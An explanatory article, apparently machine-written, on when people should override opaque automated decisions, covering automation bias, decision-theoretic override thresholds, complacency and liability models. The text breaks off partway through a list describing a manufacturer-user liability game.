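# Human override and oversight of opaque automated decisions

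## What it means to override an automated decision

A person overrides an automated decision by replacing, reversing or stopping what an automated system has decided, recommended or begun to do. For example, a doctor listening to a patient's chest with a digital stethoscope may hear a murmur, a whooshing sound that can mean a damaged heart valve. The stethoscope's software, however, classifies the heart as normal without giving a reason. The doctor can override the classification by ordering an ultrasound scan anyway, or accept it and send the patient home.

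Neither choice is plainly the careful one. HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) reports that Moshe Rancier and colleagues compared AI-assisted with ordinary listening in 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. The AI-assisted method detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, and the ordinary stethoscope detected 46.2%. A doctor who trusted only her own ears would therefore miss more than half of these cases. But the AI-assisted method also missed about one case in thirteen, and this patient could be one of those. The figures do not settle the choice, because they give the share of sick patients that each method finds, and the doctor needs to know how many patients with a murmur and a clear reading turn out to be ill.

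### Forms of oversight

Overriding a decision is one way people can intervene when they oversee an automated system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules within the European Union's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts correcting an output and halting a process as interventions, and both are overrides. It also counts flagging a case and retraining the system, which may leave the current decision unchanged.

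*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in bulk. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the outputs of clinical AI. Case-by-case approval gives the most control, but it is slow, and it becomes rubber-stamping when cases arrive too quickly. Bulk review can handle more cases but finds harm to individuals late, perhaps after their benefit payments have stopped.

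How much the person can change also matters. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a car's route planner in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A driver who sees one route and can only accept or refuse it has a veto. If the planner offers several routes, the driver's choice decides the outcome, and a driver who sets the departure time, stops and priorities along the way shapes the whole plan. They call the veto "trivial monitoring", although they grant that the power to stop a machine can be crucial to safety. However, a driver who vetoes a route still needs a better one.

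The stethoscope software is an advisory system, which makes a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person. If the doctor does nothing, the patient's case stays undecided. An acting system, such as automatic emergency braking in a car, carries out its decision unless a person intervenes, so the car brakes if the driver does nothing.

In practice, a system that only advises can come close to making the decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. In one of his cases, police search air passengers whom software has picked out from booking records. Officers may in theory ignore the software's leads, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system. This is a reasonable suspicion, based on conversations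 with people who know the practice rather than on a count of searches. He also cites the EU border agency's figure that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque when its user cannot see why it produced a given output. The cause may be secrecy, complexity, or the user's lack of time or training, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Much of this distinction comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by machine learning itself.

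Suppose the stethoscope's maker keeps its model secret to protect its intellectual property. Disclosing the model to the public, or to an auditor under a duty of confidence, would solve that problem, but *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) points out that secrecy is hard to remove because companies and governments have clear interests in it. If the maker did publish everything, the doctor would have a very long list of numerical weights and no better idea why this heart counted as normal. Burrell attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). The main remedy for complexity is a different model, simple enough for people to follow. *The Tyranny of Data?* warns that such a model might be less accurate, in which case more patients' illnesses would be missed.

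Even a simple model is opaque to a doctor who never learned to read its output. Education helps, and so do independent experts who can advise the people affected. Lack of time is a separate problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who could understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many parts for anyone to go through. A doctor with a full waiting room has the same problem with much smaller systems, and longer appointments would help her more than a statistics course.

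### Unequal information and the broken leg

The doctor and the software also work from different facts. The software may draw on more recordings than a doctor hears in a career. A machine can also take more dimensions into account than a person can, more quickly and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, as Bainbridge (1983) wrote of industrial plant computers in *Ironies of Automation*. But the doctor has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. Perhaps the patient gets breathless on the stairs, or the microphone slipped during the recording. In a welfare office, private information might be a hardship that no document records.

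The classic argument for overriding a formula is that it can leave out a rare but decisive fact. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's characteristics that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the forecast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up usefully in the data behind it.

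Meehl was not making a general case for human judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the same book reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that algorithms outperformed people. It also cites Grove and colleagues' later analysis of 136 studies, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

The broken-leg example is persuasive because the leg is certainly broken, its effect on an evening out is obvious, and anyone can read the formula and see that it doesn't include legs. The doctor who hears a murmur is in a weaker position on all three points. Many murmurs are harmless, and the microphone picked up the same sound, so the software may already have weighed the murmur and classed it as harmless. If so, the doctor is interpreting the same evidence differently rather than adding a new fact, but she can't tell because the system is opaque.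 Breathlessness on the stairs is more like the broken leg, since no recording of the heart contains it.

### Following too readily, and not readily enough

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary signs. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

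Skitka tested 80 undergraduates on a simulated flying task in which they kept a joystick on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's directive contradicted the instruments, and students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times. The aided group still responded correctly to about 89% of events overall, compared with about 84% for the unaided group, so removing the aid would have been a poor solution. Because the participants were undergraduates earning course credit rather than pilots, the specific error rates should not be applied to a cockpit.

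The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst and colleagues had people forecast real outcomes, such as the success of business students, and then choose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In the first of the five studies, participants made one choice for all ten paid forecasts, which is closer to switching a system off than to overriding it in a particular case.

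Deference means following the system's output over one's own contrary judgment, for whatever reason. A junior doctor who knows that the software is more accurate than her own ear has a good reason to defer and usually should. Other reasons can have little to do with accuracy. The EDPS describes operators who do not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

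Some of those consequences are legal. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take the care a reasonable person in their position would have. A doctor could be negligent for ignoring an alarming murmur because the software found nothing wrong, or for dismissing a warning that a competent colleague would have acted on. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable care. The injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, but not fault. Under product liability law, manufacturers, and often sellers, are responsible for harm caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Many legal systems treat product liability as a form of strict liability, though American courts often judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence.

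### The ironies of automation

Automation also changes the person who must step in. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers in these settings automated whatever they could and left the rest, including emergencies, to the operator.

She argues that this arrangement wears away the abilities it depends on. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a once-expert operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called suddenly to take over doesn't have that time. She also cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual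 attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the controls need more skill than normal. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper bases its argument on engineering practice and other people's studies, and includes no trial of its own. If the argument applies to medicine, a doctor who relies on software to listen for heart murmurs may eventually lose the skill to hear them, and so be unable to check the software's reading.

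### Two standards of success

One way to judge oversight is by whether the person and the system together do better than the system alone. If they don't, the person adds cost without improving accuracy. The result depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the person overrides, and the false override rate, which is the share of its right outputs that the person overrides. A doctor who rejected all of the software's readings would have a perfect catch rate but would also override every correct reading, making the software useless. A more lenient standard is that the pair do no worse than the person alone, and a hospital would want to know at least that before buying the software.

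*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in these experiments, human involvement often lowered performance where the AI was already better.

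*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, covers 1,955 results. On average, people paired with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI by itself, so the rest cannot show whether the person improved on it. In those 171, the pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That is a harder standard than beating the AI, because a pair can do worse than a strong person and still improve on a weak AI. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen in a given clinic.

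Meeting the lenient standard is weak evidence that people can spot errors, because trusting a system indiscriminately raises accuracy as long as the system is right often enough. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians categorised patients' throat conditions, then reviewed their answers with an AI assessment of the patient's voice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, but they were not clearly more likely to adopt the AI's recommendation when it was right than when it was wrong.

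A person may also be involved in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists correcting errors as one role among many. Others are to justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, answer for it afterwards, or slow the process down. Neither standard measures any of these. But lawmakers often do want errors caught. Crootof and colleagues cite Ben Green's count of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects that such policies assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

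### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model can prove that overriding is beneficial under stated conditions, for example when the person's private information is good enough, but it cannot show that any real doctor or judge meets those conditions. Laboratory experiments can measure whether people do. The experimenter plants the errors, so she knows the right answers and can calculate both the catch rate and the false override rate. But participants may expect errors, and they lose little by missing them. Mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers decide invented lawsuits, measure blame with similar control but no real defendant.

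Records from courts, agencies and hospitals show how people act when their decisions have real consequences. They often cannot show whether an override was right, because nobody observes the alternative. If a judge jails a defendant whom the system rated low-risk, for example, nobody learns how he would have behaved if released. Accident investigators can reconstruct a failed intervention second by second, but they seldom investigate cases in which the operator caught the mistake, so their reports explain why interventions fail but not how often. Legal texts establish who must oversee a system and who is liable when oversight fails, but not whether a person in that role could have done what the law requires.

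## When overriding improves the result: the decision theory

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers, such as "normal" or "diseased", and a reviewer may reverse any of them. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. Call the system's accuracy p, the reviewer's catch rate d and her false override rate f. The final accuracy is

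p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

The first term is the share of right answers that she leaves alone, and the second is the share of wrong answers that she reverses. Without her the accuracy would be p, so she improves the result only if (1 − p)d is larger than pf. Rearranged, the condition is

d/f > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the system is right. At 90% accuracy, the odds are 9 to 1, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

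If an automated system is right 90% of the time, 900 of every 1,000 answers are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the right answers corrects 60 and spoils 45, which raises accuracy to 91.5%. If she wrongly overrides 10% of the right answers, she spoils 90 and accuracy falls to 87%. When the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer with the same catch rate improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrides less than about 0.6% of the right answers. At 5%, she would lower accuracy from 99% to below 95%.

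She could respond by requiring stronger evidence before she overrides. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell errors from right answers, from the amount of evidence she wants before she acts. Sensitivity is z(d) − z(f), where d is the share of errors she catches, f is the share of right answers she wrongly overrides, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this measure to people checking AI-assisted work, and warns that a test which scores only caught errors "rewards suspicion". On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of right answers has a sensitivity of about 1.9. With the 90% system, her best policy is to override less, catching 42% of errors and wrongly overriding 1.8% of right answers,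 for an accuracy of 92.6%. With the 99% system, her best policy catches about 7% of errors and raises accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points over the system alone.

An indiscriminate override rule can greatly reduce accuracy. *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026) tested rules that let software, not people, switch a program's choice between two candidates. A broad rule switched 234 of 1,440 decisions, and 188 of those switches turned a correct decision into an error. Even if the other 46 were all corrections, accuracy fell by about ten points. Another rule raised accuracy from 0.91 to 0.95 on 720 decisions, but it required knowing whether each candidate would fail in a full run, which nobody knows beforehand.

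When there are more than two possible answers, the condition gets stricter, because a reviewer who rightly rejects one answer may replace it with another wrong one.

### When the reviewer merely disagrees

Suppose the reviewer judges every case herself and is right 80% of the time, while the system is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The system is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reviewer is right and the system wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those. If she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the system.

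Whether the two make errors independently affects the strength of this conclusion but not its direction. The gap between 18% and 8% equals the difference between the two accuracies, so it stays at ten points however much the errors overlap. If the reviewer were also wrong in every case the system got wrong, the system would be right in every disagreement.

Her 80% is an average, though, and she will be surer of some cases than others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the rule that a worker who wants to be accurate should keep her own answer only when her confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who is 95% sure and disagrees with a system that is 90% accurate would be right about 68% of the time. That holds only if her confidence is calibrated, meaning she is right in 95% of the cases where she feels 95% sure.

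People's choices often fail to meet the condition. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases and right advice in 66%. Once the cases where person and AI agreed are included, these figures imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. The ratio is 2.5, below the 3.3 that the condition requires. On these averages, people would have scored about 3.5 percentage points higher by accepting every answer. Results differed between tasks, however. In classifying book reviews, for example, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

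Berger and colleagues propose bringing in a second person, who judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, whenever the first person and the AI disagree. In a simulation that combined people's unaided answers, this method beat ordinary advice-taking by 4.45 points on average and required a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. By the rounded averages, it did about as well as always accepting the AI's answer, so the gain came mostly from undoing bad overrides.

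### Private information in odds

A disagreement carries more weight when it rests on a specific fact. The broken leg in Meehl's example is such a fact. Bayes' rule shows how much it should count by multiplying the prior odds that the system is wrong by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the fact is if the system is wrong than if it is right.

If a system is right 90% of the time, the prior odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. A cue that is 20 times likelier when the system is wrong changes these odds to 20 to 9, a 69% chance of error, so the person should override. The break-even ratio is still 9, because a person who overrides whenever the cue appears has a d/f equal to the cue's likelihood ratio. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the same cue gives odds of 20 to 99, a 17% chance of error. A broken leg would still justify overriding that system's prediction that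 someone will go to the cinema, because hardly anyone goes on the day they break a leg.

The doctor from the previous section, whose patient gets breathless on the stairs, has to work out the ratio herself. Suppose 60% of the patients the software wrongly clears get breathless on the stairs, compared with 3% of those it rightly clears. The ratio is then 20. But many people over 50 get breathless for other reasons. If 15% of the rightly cleared patients do, the ratio is only 4, and the chance that the software is wrong about her patient is 31%. These numbers are invented, and few doctors would know the real ones. She also needs the starting odds of an error for patients like hers, which may differ from those implied by the software's overall accuracy.

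Private information does seem to help in some settings. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a demand forecast. Their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, for which the software had little history, but lowered profits on declining products and on average. *Man and machine* (2026) also reports that extra case details helped researchers predict the decisions of judges who outperformed an algorithm, but not those of judges who did worse.

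### What opacity takes away

The ratio of 20 holds only if the system ignored the cue. If the system already gave the cue its proper weight, a person who adds it counts it twice, and the true ratio is close to 1. (It may be somewhat higher, because a cue that points to disease suggests that the reading was a close call, which the label "normal" doesn't show.) The user of an opaque system has to guess whether it counted the cue.

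Even a rough guess about whether the system used the cue can change the decision. If she thinks it equally likely that the system used the cue or missed it, the ratio falls to the average of 20 and 1, which is 10.5. The chance of error is then 54%, barely enough to override. If she puts the chance that the system missed the cue below about 42%, she should keep the system's answer. These figures assume that the cue is equally common among right answers whether or not the system used it. Knowing what data go into a system therefore helps a great deal, even if nobody can follow the computation.

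The value of a second opinion also depends on how much new information it adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI had read exactly the same evidence in the same way, the second flag would leave the chance at 6.5%.

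In their model, the person and the AI each see part of a common pool of cues, and overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who weighed all this correctly would always gain from the AI's advice and add something to it. The problem is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it isn't.

Even with correlation neglect, the AI's advice improves a person's judgment if overlap is below one half. Above that, advice from a weak AI makes her judgment worse. Suppose her own evidence is as precise as her prior knowledge, with precision defined as the inverse of the variance, and overlap is 67%. By the model's formulas, an AI with less than about 68% of her precision harms her judgment. Between 68% and 110%, the pair outperform either alone, and above 110% the AI does better alone. If overlap is 45%, she improves the result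 until the AI has about 155% of her precision. Above 75% overlap, the pair are never the best option.

These thresholds describe people who blend two estimates into one, whereas an override picks one answer and discards the other. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, but there is some evidence that people neglect it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also neglected the overlap with their own information.

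### Unequal costs, delay and safe actions

So far every error has counted the same. Let a be the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and b the harm from overriding a right one. A person should override when the chance that the output is wrong exceeds b/(a + b). If missing valve disease is 20 times as harmful as ordering a needless ultrasound, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A doctor who believed that one in ten "normal" readings was wrong should therefore scan every patient with a normal reading, and the software would save her no scans. Over many cases, overriding now improves the result when d/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (b/a).

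Driverless trains have a similar imbalance. If the software mistakes an object for a person, the train brakes needlessly, which might only cause a delay, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Failing to detect a person on the track could kill them.

In practice, overseers' decisions depend on the downsides they perceive in errors and interventions. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until it seems to warrant intervention, with these perceived downsides shaping how they interpret it. The downsides may include personal ones, such as blame, which can shift the overseer's threshold for intervening away from the one that would be best for the patient or passenger.

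Stepping in takes effort too. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes this effort in a formal model of a person who can shut a system down. Suppose letting the system run gains 10 units if it causes no harm and loses 90 if it does. If stepping in takes no effort, she should do so once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. If the effort is equivalent to losing 5 units, the threshold rises to 15%, because below that, letting the system run loses less than 5 units on average.

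Often she can find out more before deciding. A check that settles whether the system is right is worth at most the expected harm of accepting or overriding its decision now, whichever is lower. Suppose either mistake would do 100 units of harm. If the system has a 54% chance of being wrong, overriding it leaves a 46% chance of a mistake, so the check is worth up to 46 units. If the system has only a 2% chance of being wrong, she would accept its decision, and the check is worth at most 2 units. The delay has to do less harm than this. A patient with a stable murmur can usually wait for an ultrasound, but a driver approaching a stopped lorry cannot wait for more evidence.

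A safe action, such as slowing the car or continuing someone's benefit payments during a review, limits the harm while the person is unsure. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding the automated decision would each cause 100 units of harm, and the safe action would cause 10, the safe action is best when the chance that the automated decision is wrong is between 10% and 90%. If the safe action would cause more than 50 units of harm, it is never best.

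Designers can also limit a system to the decisions where its errors do least harm. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, describe a tool planned by New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault. The corporation handles around two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The tool can accept a simple claim, such as one for stitching a cut, and passes the rest to staff. Because it cannot decline claims, its errors can cost the public fund money but cannot wrongly refuse anyone treatment.

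An action may be less reversible than it looks. When a software agent makes a mistake, an engineer may be able to restore its files to an earlier state, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this can leave outside consequences in place, such as an email the agent has already sent. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs.

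Decisions that depend on one another need more care than the simple condition suggests. Suppose a system recommends stopping one drug today because it plans to start another tomorrow. If tomorrow's doctor overrides the second step, the patient gets neither drug, although either doctor's own plan might have worked. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in sequences of decisions, even rare departures from an algorithm's advice can produce results arbitrarily worse than either the algorithm's plan or existing practice. They also construct examples in which following only some of the advice works better than both. They propose designing the advice on the assumption that people will follow only some of it, which may mean recommending a plan that would not be the best if everyone followed it.

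### Complacency and the case for restricting the tools

All these calculations treat the catch rate as fixed, but people may watch a system less closely the better it works. Zerilli and colleagues call this the control problem, the tendency to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident" when overseeing a reliable system. The danger arises when a system works well enough for people to trust it but still makes serious mistakes, because users stay alert to an unreliable system, and inattention to a nearly perfect one does little harm. Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that experts are as susceptible as novices and that training does little to help.

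They conclude that, "except in certain special circumstances", people should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human" in the relevant domain or subdomain. They favour dividing a task by subdomain, so that the machine handles the parts it does better, without interference, and people do the rest as active work rather than monitoring.

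The exception covers plainly imperfect tools that use information or methods unavailable to people, such as some predictions of reoffending. Zerilli and colleagues think users will not trust these tools enough to become complacent, but urge great caution because complacency could return as the tools improve. They also see promise in catch trials, in which the organisation plants errors to keep its reviewers alert, but acknowledge that caseworkers might start to dismiss odd-looking real cases as tests.

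The accuracy formula helps explain their condition. A completely complacent reviewer overrides nothing, so d and f are zero and the final accuracy is p. The tool then improves on her unaided judgment only if p is higher than her unaided accuracy.

But the standard is somewhat unclear, because the paper treats "better than human" and "near perfect" as much the same. One of its examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. The software beat the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time, and a complacent user would accept all of those errors.

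People are not always complacent, either. In Berger and colleagues' data, participants rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. But those participants were making active judgments, while much of the research behind the control problem concerns people monitoring aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants. The data therefore cast more doubt on applying the control problem argument to advisory systems than on its original application to monitoring. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the research on oversight mixed overall and cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors.

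A tool that is less accurate than a person can also be useful if their errors differ. If a person is 80% accurate, a tool is 75% accurate, and a second person who is 80% accurate decides when they disagree, Berger and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of 88%, assuming independent errors. Real errors tend to coincide, so the gain would be smaller, but people would miss it if they judged the tool only by whether it is more accurate than a person.

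### Trained judgment with opaque systems

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue that a person of good character and experience can use an opaque system responsibly without understanding its inner workings. In their main example, the military, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, but the soldier may be bathing or enjoying the sunshine, and a human might see a reason to hold fire. The person may be right to override the system even though its output is accurate. The formulas above can account for this only if someone first decides what counts as a right answer.

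They also think people can improve the catch rate through experience, by learning the signs that a system is nearing its limits, much as an animal handler does with an animal. But they mention in another context that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, which would make that knowledge less useful. The paper offers philosophical argument rather than measurements, so it leaves open how often people's intuitions about a system's limits are right.

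Wood and Rebera recommend avoiding opaque systems by default, in favour of direct human action or systems that people can understand. They allow an exception because they see judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can use up. They imagine a commander who can manage the current threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If no colleague or simpler system can help, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system, perhaps giving it full control of targeting, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

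They raise and answer two objections. Some commanders may lack the judgment this requires, in which case their superiors should take the decision away from them. Relying on the system may also erode people's skills, so they recommend delegating only when necessary. A commander who has delegated properly should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, and if she has plenty, she delegated too soon. They admit that they have no sure remedy for the loss of a particular skill when the same task is always delegated first.

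The advice to finish nearly exhausted seems risky. A commander with nothing in reserve cannot respond well to a surprise, or to a failure of the system she has just put in charge. She must also judge how exhausted she is, and tired people may be bad at this.

Both papers start from a presumption against the tools, but they disagree about when to lift it. For a high-stakes task, Zerilli and colleagues want a system to make considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Wood and Rebera compare the system with what the particular person can do in their current state. A system that is slightly worse than a rested commander but better than an exhausted one would normally fail Zerilli and colleagues' test, but Wood and Rebera might allow it.

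## How liability changes the choice to override: economic models

A person deciding whether to override a system may also consider the penalty she would face for a mistake, such as damages, a disciplinary hearing or a lost promotion. Let A be her penalty if she follows the system and it is wrong, and B her penalty if she overrides it and it was right. She minimises her expected penalty by overriding only when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds B/(A + B). This threshold equals the one for minimising harm, b/(a + b), only if the penalty for each mistake is proportional to the harm it does.

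Suppose software recommends stopping a claimant's benefit payments, and a benefits officer has evidence that the recommendation is 69% likely to be wrong. Assume that cutting off an honest claimant and continuing to pay a dishonest one would each do 100 units of harm. If her employer blames both mistakes equally, she can minimize her expected blame by overriding when the chance of error is above 50%, so she overrides. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to 75% and she defers. Deferring reduces her expected blame, but it does 69 units of harm to others on average, 38 more than the 31 from overriding.

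Blame can also lead officers to override too often. If wrongly following the software brings three times as much blame as wrongly overriding it, the threshold falls to 25%. An officer who puts the chance of error at 31% will then override, although the software is probably right. This also causes 38 units of unnecessary harm on average.

The threshold for overriding depends only on the ratio of A to B. An article in JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a system that discriminates. If both kinds of blame doubled, these social workers would have more reason to check each case carefully, but their threshold for overriding would stay the same because the ratio would not change.

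The same liability rule can make it riskier to override a system or to follow it, depending on what the system recommends. Dai and Singh (2021) describe a rule that holds doctors liable if they depart from standard care and the patient is harmed. In their example, the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug suits most patients, but some need more. The rule protects the standard dose whether the doctor or the software proposes it, so a doctor takes a legal risk by overriding software that recommends that dose or by following software that recommends a higher one.

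### When a recommendation becomes the default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a similar threshold into a model of advice. A designer creates software that recommends a safe or a risky action, such as jailing or releasing a defendant. A judge sees the recommendation and decides using it and private information from the courtroom. Judge and designer want the same outcomes, but the judge suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. If either mistake does 1 unit of harm and the extra loss is 2, her total loss is 3 for a wrong override and 1 for wrongly following the recommendation. She therefore overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong, the same threshold as before.

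In their simplest example, the judge and the software each see a random number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant is a mistake if their numbers add up to 1 or more. The software recommends release when its number is at most one half. By the model's formulas, if both mistakes are equally harmful, the judge errs in 25% of cases alone and in 12.5% with advice and no extra cost. An extra cost of 2 in both directions raises her error rate with advice to 15.6%. As the cost grows further, the rate approaches 25%, because she departs from the advice only when she is certain.

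Advice can make decisions worse than they would be without it. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, weak software is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is wrong in about 73% of cases. If the judge is blamed equally for wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring, she overrides every time and stays at 80%. If wrongly overriding brings enough extra blame that she must be 75% sure the software is wrong before she overrides it, she defers every time and her accuracy falls to 60%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings decisions are better without recommendations, whatever rule the designer uses to issue them.

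They also derive this extra penalty for a wrong override from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, by assuming that people treat the recommended action as their reference point. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a wrong override feels twice as bad as wrongly following the recommendation, and the threshold is 67% even if no employer, court or anyone else assigns blame.

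When the penalty comes from institutions, it often falls more heavily on one kind of error. Doctors are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary test, and no one observes when a judge jails someone needlessly. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect people to be most reluctant to take a risky action against safe advice, and suggest that the software recommend the safe action less often. They also suggest a neutral "don't know" response for uncertain cases. If this response carries no penalty, the designer can always use it in a way that makes the person and machine together at least as accurate as the better of the two alone, with errors weighted by their severity.

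All this assumes that the judge wants the right outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if she cares too little about one kind of mistake, pressure to follow the advice may improve her decisions. A hospital with careless doctors might reasonably want to discourage them from overriding it.

### Sharing liability with the manufacturer

So far the system's accuracy and the person's evidence have been fixed, but liability can affect both. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that sells predictions to a user whose decisions may harm a third party, such as a doctor's patient. The game proceeds as follows:

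1. A policymaker decides what share of any damages the user pays. The manufacturer pays the rest.
2. The manufacturer, a monopolist, chooses the system's accuracy and its price.
3. The user decides whether to buy the system, and sees its prediction if she does.
4. She chooses how much effort to put into her own judgment, which nobody else can observe.
5. A fixed rule turns the prediction and whatever she has learned into a safe or a risky decision.

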